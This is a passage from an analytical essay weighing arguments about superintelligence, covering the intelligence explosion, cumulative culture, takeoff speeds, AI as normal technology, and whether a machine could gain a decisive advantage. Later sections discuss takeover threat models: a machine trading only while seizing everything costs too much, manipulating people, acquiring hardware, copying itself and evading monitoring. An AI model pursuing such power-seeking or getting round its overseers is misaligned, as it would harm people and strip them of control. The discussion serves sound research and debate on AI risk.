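Human generality can also be a reason to doubt that any higher kind of mind is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that a person could in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to computers. Early calculating machines could each do a few jobs. Once a machine can follow any program, extra parts can make it faster or let it store more, but they don't expand what it can compute. Deutsch thinks there is a similar threshold for explanation, and that humans have crossed it. If so, a machine could differ from us only in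 speed and memory, and we can get more of both by using computers ourselves.

Deutsch's view, if correct, would undermine the popular idea that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. No chimpanzee will ever understand a nuclear reactor, but Deutsch holds that we could understand anything a machine built, given enough time.

Computer scientists can define exactly what a universal computer is, but nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove anything similar about it, so the comparison is only suggestive. Universality also leaves room for large differences in practice. Einstein's colleagues were universal explainers too, but they didn't find general relativity. Two universal computers with the same speed and memory can differ enormously in performance if one has a good search program and the other tries every possibility in order. The order in which a mind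 tries ideas may matter as much as the range of ideas it could eventually understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could be enough to make a machine dangerous. A patient person with a pencil can follow any program, so they could play the same moves as a chess computer. But at one step a second, without sleep, they would need almost 32 years to do what a processor that takes a billion steps a second does in one second, so they would lose on time. They would lose a race to find a flaw in a bank's software or to design a weapon for the same reason, even if they could eventually have understood the winning idea.

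Deutsch's point that people can use computers too is a better reply, but it works only while the human contributes something. A chess player who uses a strong program plays superb chess mostly by following the program's recommendations.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The most famous argument that machines would go far beyond us comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1966 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

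Most of this argument is plausible. If an ultraintelligent machine is the best thing people can design, and it is better at design than they are, then it can presumably design something better than itself. But the argument doesn't show how large the improvements will be. Each machine could design a better one, with the improvements shrinking so quickly that the total improvement stays small.

Chalmers tries to fill this gap. In his version, people build AI at the human level, then AI+, which exceeds the most intelligent human, and then AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on his *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compares Turing with an average person.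 He calls the difference between them relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

A simple model shows how much depends on this thesis. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points of ability, and each improvement makes possible a next one $r$ times as large. The total gain after $n$ rounds is

$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots + 10r^{n-1} = 10 \cdot \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

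if $r$ is not 1, and $10n$ if it is. When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches $10/(1-r)$.

| $r$ | Gain after 10 rounds | Gain after 50 rounds | Most it can ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 185 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | No limit |

Chalmers's thesis implies that $r$ is at least as high as in the bottom row. If a machine starts at 100 points and each generation is 10% better than the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, so $r$ is 1.1. The values 0.95 and 1.1 are too close for anyone to tell by reasoning alone which is right, yet after 50 rounds a machine with the higher value has gained about 60 times as much as one with the lower value.

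The model leaves out time. If every round takes a year, $r = 1$ means a gain of ten points a year, which is hardly an explosion. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, but the later rounds would have to take less time than any experiment. Also, $r$ can change. It presumably has to fall below 1 eventually, since physics limits what any computer can do, but we don't know how far above the human level that would happen.

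The points are the most dubious part. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. So we can't say whether 50 points would be a lot. If 10 points separate a competent engineer from the best one who ever lived, a machine with $r$ = 0.8 could be alarming even without an explosion.

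### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), the main philosophical critic of the intelligence explosion, is willing to assume that machines might approach human intelligence. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He first argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In one model Bostrom uses, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth that looks like this for a while usually levels off. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but the population has reached only a little over eight billion.

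Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more on it. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. He says cleverer researchers don't solve the problem, because it comes from the ideas that are left to find and not from the researchers' ability.

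This is a good point, but a large enough number of researchers might still find many new ideas. If the number of artificial researchers really grew 25-fold each year, it would make up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity within one year, which took the chip industry 43 years. Whether the number could keep growing that fast depends on whether Thorstad's other reasons hold.

One of these is bottlenecks. If developers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, as in the ten-year project above. Building better hardware requires digging mines and constructing factories, and Thorstad doesn't expect all of that work to become thousands of times faster overnight. Another is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat.

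Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains.

Machine ability can grow linearly, without an explosion, and still leave people far behind. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. Steady gains on that scale took chess programs from losing to amateurs to easily beating Magnus Carlsen.

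Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his example can't show that returns won't diminish over many generations of machines. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, in which case the example is about design skill, not general intelligence.

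Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a similar case with an equation. Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence $I$ as design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of making further improvements. If both increase in a straight line as the machine gets smarter, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{cI + d}$$

and for large $I$ the rate settles down to the constant $a/c$. Growth is then linear. Benthall adds that a machine can't improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting its own code, because even perfect reasoning can extract only so much from the data it has. That is true, but people are nowhere near perfect reasoning. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

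### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet cited the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of our problem-solving ability lies in our civilisation's books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. Most people with extremely high IQs don't achieve anything extraordinary, so he expected the rest of the system would soon limit the gains from improving the brain alone. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, yet it seems to advance at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grows exponentially.

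Yudkowsky argued in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the No Free Lunch theorem is irrelevant because we don't live in a randomly chosen universe, and in ours humans outdo chimpanzees across a huge range of problems. He reasoned that brains must matter a good deal, since a chimpanzee surrounded by human civilisation doesn't learn to do science. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over many centuries.

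Yudkowsky seems to be right about the theorem and about chimpanzees. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, since a program can play millions of games of Go in a simulation but can't do the same with drug trials. Chollet's observation about science fits Thorstad's evidence. However, the scientists of 2000 had the same kind of brains as those of 1900, so the history of science can show what happens when civilisation adds more researchers and better tools, but not what happens when the researchers themselves keep getting smarter.

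Chollet's emphasis on civilisation also poses a difficulty for his conclusion, because language models start out with much of civilisation's written knowledge.

### Algorithmic progress

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year.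 At that rate, training an equally good model two years later takes about a thirty-sixth as much computation.

This weakens the objection that progress will stop when chips stop improving. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is coming, because the companies have also been putting far more into research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

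Economists combine these facts by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also calls this ratio $r$. In many models, once AI does all the research on AI software, progress explodes even on a fixed stock of chips if the ratio is above 1, and slows down if it is below. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and research inputs grow fourfold, the ratio is ln 6 / ln 4, or about 1.3. If inputs grow eightfold instead, it is about 0.9. Nobody outside the companies knows the inputs well enough to choose between these figures, and much of the spending on computing goes on serving customers rather than research.

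Even the sixfold figure may be misleading, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient at a large one. Companies have been enlarging their training runs, so they see the larger benefit, but they would not see it if their stock of chips were fixed. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, given how companies probably measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

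Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got a one-off boost from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. If Anthropic got the same boost a year later, its pace should stay at the new level, whereas a feedback loop should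 make it keep rising.

Progress is hard to measure here too. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that one measure of OpenAI's progress, how well its models predict text before further training, has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the preceding years. Improvement on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much. Thorstad and Lewis would both expect something like this.

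### What the mathematics shows

Events have largely settled whether machines can surpass people in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open problems. Within a few months, AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens, which djbinder considers unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude.

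The results seem to involve more than brute force. One mathematician whose methods appeared in two of OpenAI's solutions calls them "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Finding solutions was also cheap. OpenAI put the cost for ten open problems at roughly $2,000, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

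This is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are near the peak of possible intelligence, since mathematics is one of the things people have tried hardest to be good at. It is compatible with Deutsch's view, because people can still study the proofs. But *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an archive of 17 million lines of code. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all, so a difference in speed and memory alone can be quite large.

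How much this tells us about other domains depends on why mathematics was suitable. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct proofs, and the model can make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Nearly all of the 300 answers will still be wrong, so the model is reliable only if a checker can pick out a correct one.

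Some dangerous skills, such as hacking, are like this, because a program can test in seconds whether an attack on a computer system works. In persuasion, military strategy and running a company, results take months to arrive, depend on luck and often can't be repeated. So we should expect machines to surpass people at hacking well before they surpass them at politics, and superhuman mathematics is only modest evidence that they will ever surpass people at politics.

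AI research is somewhere in between. Developers can measure whether a new algorithm trains a better model, so a machine might get very good at finding one, but each large test takes a lot of expensive computing. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and Epoch AI found current models weakest at that kind of judgement. If they stay weak at it, people will remain a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If they improve as quickly as they did at mathematics, that bottleneck could disappear within a few years, leaving the supply of chips and the time experiments take as the remaining limits.

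## Whether better problem-solving brings power over the world

A machine could prove theorems better than any mathematician and still have no power over anyone. The usual reason for expecting more from a superhuman problem-solver is a comparison with gorillas. An adult male gorilla is about twice as heavy as a man and much stronger, but only about a thousand mountain gorillas are left, and whether they survive depends mostly on what people do about farming, tourism and poaching. Bostrom says that the fate of gorillas now rests more with us than with them, and he worries that ours could come to rest with machines in the same way. Roughly, the argument is:

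> Humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
> Therefore, machines more intelligent than humans would control the fate of humans.

The premise is hard to deny if it means only that something about human minds helps explain why humans have power over gorillas and not the reverse. But the conclusion needs the stronger claim that the problem-solving ability of individual humans gave our species control. Only then should we expect a machine with more of that ability to take control from us. In his essay for MIRI, Soares attributes human dominance to intelligence rather than strength or agility. He is surely right to rule out strength and agility, but there is another possible explanation for human dominance besides intelligence.

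### Lost explorers and poisonous roots

That candidate is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). In a passage quoted in DeLong's *What is man that thou art mindful*, Henrich describes humans as weak, slow and dependent on cooked food, though nobody is born knowing how to cook. He adds that we are "not so impressive" when we compete with other apes at solving problems. He thinks our ancestors began learning from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, probably over a million years ago, and that natural selection then favoured people who learned well from others.

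If individual intelligence were enough, clever adults should be able to work out how to live in an unfamiliar place. Several groups of explorers have tested this by accident. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) describes one case in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*. In 1846, sea ice trapped two well-equipped British ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic trip, and the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every member of the expedition died. Some fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how.

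Inuit in the central Arctic had a lot to teach, and nobody could have invented all of it in one winter. They made parkas from caribou skins that they had stretched, scraped, moistened and stretched again, and wore them with three layers of stockings and two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed cold enough not to melt. The comparison with Franklin isn't entirely fair, since his expedition brought more than a hundred men at once, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed them all.

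In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia had a similar problem with food. Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers didn't want to depend on people they considered inferior, so they gathered nardoo themselves, ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen the Aboriginal people do. But they missed one step, roasting the seed cases first. The cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, and Levy thinks this probably hastened their deaths.

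Henrich's best example is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the parts, and leave some of them for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so most of this work looks pointless. But small doses of cyanide cause harm over years. A clever cook who skipped the steps that seem useless would save hours every day but slowly poison the family.

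In cases like this, it helps to copy other people without understanding why they do what they do, and young children seem inclined to do so. In one experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adult.

### Apes, toddlers and large brains

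In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared humans with other apes more systematically by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests, such as finding a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, involved space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tests involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was trying to do.

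On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the two ape species only 33% to 36%. This pattern fits Henrich's view that what sets humans apart is mainly their ability to learn from others.

However, a two-year-old is an odd representative of human intelligence. Many of the apes were much older, and the children would soon have outperformed them on the physical tasks too. That might be because the children's brains were still developing or because other people were teaching them, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The experimenters were also all human, which may have made the social tasks harder for the apes.

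David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* (2023) that humans had large brains long before they had much power. Levy similarly dates *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and modern human behaviour to about 50,000. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and before then there were fewer than ten million people. There are now more than eight billion, with brains of about the same size, so brain size can't explain the increase.

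The claim that early humans had little power may go too far, though. Hunter-gatherers settled every continent except Antarctica and probably helped to wipe out mammoths and many other large animals. A long delay in gaining power also doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant. If intelligence brings power mainly by letting people add to what they inherit, we would expect power to arrive slowly, especially when each generation has to learn everything again by watching and listening.

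Intelligence may be what makes cumulative culture possible. As Yudkowsky points out, a chimpanzee living among humans doesn't learn science. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose view Levy opposes, argues that people could settle almost everywhere because they alone have a general intelligence that copes with new problems. Somebody also had to notice that roasted nardoo was safer. Levy says that choosing between two techniques often takes very little intelligence, as when one bow clearly shoots better than another. This is plausible for bows but less so for nuclear reactors, whose designers relied on calculation. Levy thinks that even science owes its success more to its structure and division of labour than to lone geniuses.

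Levy accepts that intelligence was necessary for human success and denies only that it was sufficient. A chimpanzee at a university would achieve little because it lacks the intelligence, and a genius alone in the Arctic would achieve little because they lack the accumulated knowledge. The gorilla analogy should therefore include both factors. Humans control the fate of gorillas because human minds can accumulate knowledge and have done so for a very long time. A machine with a better mind would also need that knowledge, or a quick way to get it.

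### Levy's two kinds of machine

Levy expects machines to become more intelligent than people this century but doubts that this will give them control over our fate. He thinks a machine without culture would lack our main advantage, a bit like Franklin's crew with faster brains. He admits that it might outcompete us in some other way, as people outcompete birds without learning to fly, but he thinks we expect it to win largely because we have misunderstood our own success.

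Perhaps culture only makes up for human weaknesses that machines could avoid. For example, people look for evidence that supports their own theories, and science works partly because rivals look for evidence against them. An unbiased machine might not need rivals. Levy replies that some of these weaknesses are unavoidable. The choice of a restaurant could depend on the price, the weather, the distance to your next appointment or the phase of the moon. No mind can consider everything, however much computing power it has, so every mind needs shortcuts, which sometimes fail. Favoring one's own theory may also help a group by giving each theory a determined defender and several determined critics.

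A machine could also just read what humans have written, which Levy noted in 2016 was "all conveniently digitized". He argued that a fixed stock of knowledge would help the machine outdo us only if the world stopped changing, and that otherwise the machine would have to keep adding to it. He also believes that some know-how can't be fully put into words.

Companies have since trained their models on this kind of material, so nobody is building Levy's machine without culture. A language model trained on his article can tell you to roast nardoo. Knowledge may also spread much more efficiently among machines than among people, because developers can give an improvement to every copy of a model at once. In *The Problem*, MIRI adds that computers can have far more working memory and storage than a brain and that current systems already write far faster than people.

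Machines still don't inherit everything people know. Nobody has written down everything that a good welder or an experienced engineer at a chip factory knows. One copy of a model also doesn't automatically learn from another's mistakes, since developers have to collect the experience and train on it. Nor is knowledge the same as power, since a library holds a great deal of knowledge but has no power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a technology for organising society, and call it a scandal that the 1990s dream of a superintelligent takeover still shapes debate. Unlike libraries, however, AI agents can write software and carry out plans.

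Levy accepts that machines could develop their own culture and that it might give them the power to marginalise or eliminate us. He is optimistic because groups think better when their members disagree. A group of similar minds tends to become more extreme in its existing beliefs. He argues that machines would therefore have a reason to keep humans around, in good enough conditions to do useful thinking, and that we could adopt many of their innovations.

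This is not much comfort. People value gorillas partly because they value biological diversity, and we still control what happens to gorillas. A machine that wanted different opinions might need only a few thousand humans, and it would have less use for them as their abilities fell behind its own. Chess programmers, for example, don't improve their programs by asking grandmasters to disagree with them. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so the machines would have some reason to want variety, but they might get it from other machines. Levy concedes that machines might simulate diversity well enough to do without us, and says he has no decisive argument that things will go well.

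### Christiano on chimpanzees

The comparison with other apes also suggests that power might arrive suddenly. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, yet only humans have been to the moon. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes how people like Yudkowsky take this to mean that there may be some "secret sauce" of intelligence, and that a mind with it can advance very quickly. If so, an AI system might be only a little better than the last by most measures but enormously more powerful.

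The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a reason for doubt. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill in technology, science or culture. A chimpanzee needs to find fruit and get on with other chimpanzees, and a slightly better grasp of engineering would hardly help. Easy improvements in engineering ability could therefore go unmade for millions of years. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano says he would not be surprised if some "simple changes to chimps" greatly improved their abilities in technology, science and culture. Once those abilities became an advantage, evolution could make the changes quickly.

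AI companies, by contrast, are constantly trying to make their systems more useful. They will probably make the easy improvements as they find them, and somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first. Christiano therefore expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

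If Christiano is right, we can learn little about jumps in AI from the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Whether he is right depends partly on how thoroughly developers look for simple improvements. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that there probably were such changes and asks whether people will keep finding and pursuing the equivalent ones in AI. They may not always do so. For example, training models to reason at length, which seems to have sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, may have been an easy improvement that companies could have made earlier.

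Christiano's reasoning also gives grounds to expect smooth progress only in abilities that developers are working on. Companies work hard on programming, so models should improve at it fairly smoothly. Few companies deliberately train models to win political struggles. If winning them depends on skills that nobody is measuring, models could improve at it as abruptly as apes did at engineering.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

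The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the comparison between species is a mistake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's impact depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown enormously while human biology has stayed about the same, because people make tools and learn to use them. They consider AI another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than *people using AI*.

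"Normal" is a misleading word for their view, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

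The best-known reply is *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* (2025) by AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single meaning, so a long thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person, and a hot-air balloon might have negative weight. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person, and AI Futures Project argues that a machine could likewise be so much more intelligent than us that the borderline cases wouldn't matter.

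The joke is effective against the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but not against the claim that intelligence and power are different. A jumbo jet, for example, is much larger than its pilot, but the pilot still controls where it goes.

AI Futures Project has a better reply about who uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts have been slow to adopt modern AI for important decisions. AI Futures Project replies that individuals adopt it without waiting for institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also thinks the most important users will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed AI contracts worth $800 million. Slow adoption elsewhere may not matter much if these users adopt AI quickly.

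Another disagreement is about particular skills. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. It argues that exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best, as superforecasters did when they beat earlier pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this partly supports their view, because people improve when they get better tools and data. They add that forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of calculation can be decisive. These predictions can be tested. If machines were much more persuasive than any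 person, they could get people to remove many of the external limits on them.

The two camps also agree on a lot. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors from both camps say that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool unless and until strong AGI arrives. They also expect it to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. So their main disagreement is about what would happen after AI became much more capable than that.

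### Which bottlenecks would stop a takeover

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They divide views of AI by whether they take its potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Many heads of AI companies, and even some of the industry's strongest critics, take the potential seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and say too few people do.

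Their example is medicine. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They think the next question should be how to make trials faster and more efficient. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

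Published replies to the 2026 statement are hard to find, and the clearest one, Neely's *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), mostly agrees with it. Neely, who advises organisations, says that approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms now hold them back, and that the limits of AI rarely do. He adds that an organisation that redesigns these too quickly may destroy controls it later needs. The 2026 LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, grants that adoption can be slow but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI, which it says might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already compare AI to electricity, some of this disagreement is about the word "normal".

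Most examples in this debate are of people using AI legitimately, which limits what they show about a takeover. Rules and professional norms limit only those who follow them or fear the penalty. A drug company has to complete clinical trials before it can sell a medicine, but someone who wants to release a virus doesn't need approval. Procurement rules don't slow down thieves either, and AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems during tests.

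Physical bottlenecks are different because they affect everyone. Anyone who wants an army of robots needs factories, metal and electricity, and an untested weapon may not work. The slow spread of AI through the economy is therefore good evidence that machines won't transform medicine overnight, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't seize power.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but their guide says that their argument about safety is mainly that people can control AI systems, for example by monitoring and auditing them, even without first giving them the right goals. AI Futures Project replies that this would work against ordinary criminals but not against an opponent like Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which can get around most security measures. A superintelligence may be able to do the same, but a machine only slightly more capable than its overseers would find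 it much harder, especially if the overseers had good AI systems helping them.

### Could a machine gain a decisive advantage?

Soares was less sure of his claim about power than of his other three. He agrees that even a very intelligent machine would at first have good reason to take part in the human economy. A machine that wanted stamps would probably begin by earning money to buy them. But a selfish agent trades only as long as trading pays better than taking what it wants. If trade would bring the machine $T$, and seizing everything would bring $S$ at a cost of $C$, the machine should trade only while

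$$T > S - C$$

At present $C$ would be enormous, because people would switch the machine off or fight back. A decisive technological or strategic advantage is, in effect, anything that would make $C$ small enough for the machine to stop trading. Soares's extreme example is a machine that invents nanomachines and uses them to turn as much matter as possible, including people, into stamps.

He gives several reasons to expect that a machine could get such an advantage. Many powerful technologies seem possible but don't exist yet. Humans coordinate more slowly and less well than software could. In many past conflicts, the side with better technology dominated the other. So a machine could gain an advantage by doing science faster or better than humans, particularly if it could also manipulate people, acquire hardware and copy itself. He concludes that the answer is "still a clear 'yes'".

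History only partly supports his view. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. But he had many thousands of local allies who wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and smallpox caused much of the death toll. A machine's technological advantage may likewise help it most when its opponents are divided. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still failed to keep its preferred government in power. But it was trying to govern the country, which is harder than destroying it, so a machine that didn't need living subjects might have an easier task.

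Conquerors could also do physical work themselves, while an AI system depends on people to supply its chips and electricity. If it removed those people before it had robots to replace them, it would soon stop working. It would need human collaborators or a large robot industry, which would take time to build, and people might notice in the meantime. Soares's nanomachines would solve this problem, but nobody knows whether anything like them is feasible.

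The machine would probably also have other AIs as rivals. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first creates sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. The advantage from a head start depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If AI's military usefulness doubles every two years, the leader's systems will be about 1.2 times as useful as those of its nearest rival, which would hardly be decisive. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as useful. A single machine is therefore much more likely to gain a decisive advantage in a rapid intelligence explosion than in a takeoff like Christiano's.

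People who expect a decisive advantage often have a very large gap in ability in mind. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that someone who had an AI as far above us as we are above ants would "probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". That is quite plausible, and an AI that nobody controlled might have the same advantage. But we can infer little from this about the first machine to be slightly better than the best human experts, which would face eight billion people with armies, power stations and other AI systems. Soares's "clear yes" seems reasonable for machines far beyond us but too confident for the first ones to surpass us. The other AI systems would help us, though, only if their goals were compatible with ours. If all of them had goals that conflicted with ours, people could lose control even though no single machine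 could defeat the rest.

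## Whether a general problem-solver would have goals that conflict with ours

People want things such as food, status and children because ancestors who lacked these wants left fewer descendants, not because people are general problem-solvers. People can also solve a problem without caring about the goal, as when a lawyer finds the best argument for a client whose cause she dislikes. So the human case doesn't show that a machine with general ability would want anything, let alone something that conflicts with what people want.

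Anyone who expects general problem-solvers to have goals that conflict with ours has to argue both that the machines will be agents, which choose actions to bring about outcomes, and that people would object to those outcomes.

### Three reasons to expect agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Grace (2022) gives three reasons to expect agents, then explains why she doubts them. The simplest is that agents are worth money. A system that only answers questions needs a person to work out what to ask and what to do with the answers. An agent given an objective can do that work too, which saves the person's wages.

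In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a similar point by treating autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. Aguirre thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine would need the same combination to replace them completely. Companies therefore have a strong motive to build such a machine, though he wants governments to stop them and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. Since then, companies have started selling general models that work for hours without supervision, so he and Grace were right about the demand.

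Another reason is that training may produce agents even when nobody intends it. A system trained to do well at long and varied tasks may learn to plan towards a goal because planning helps it succeed.

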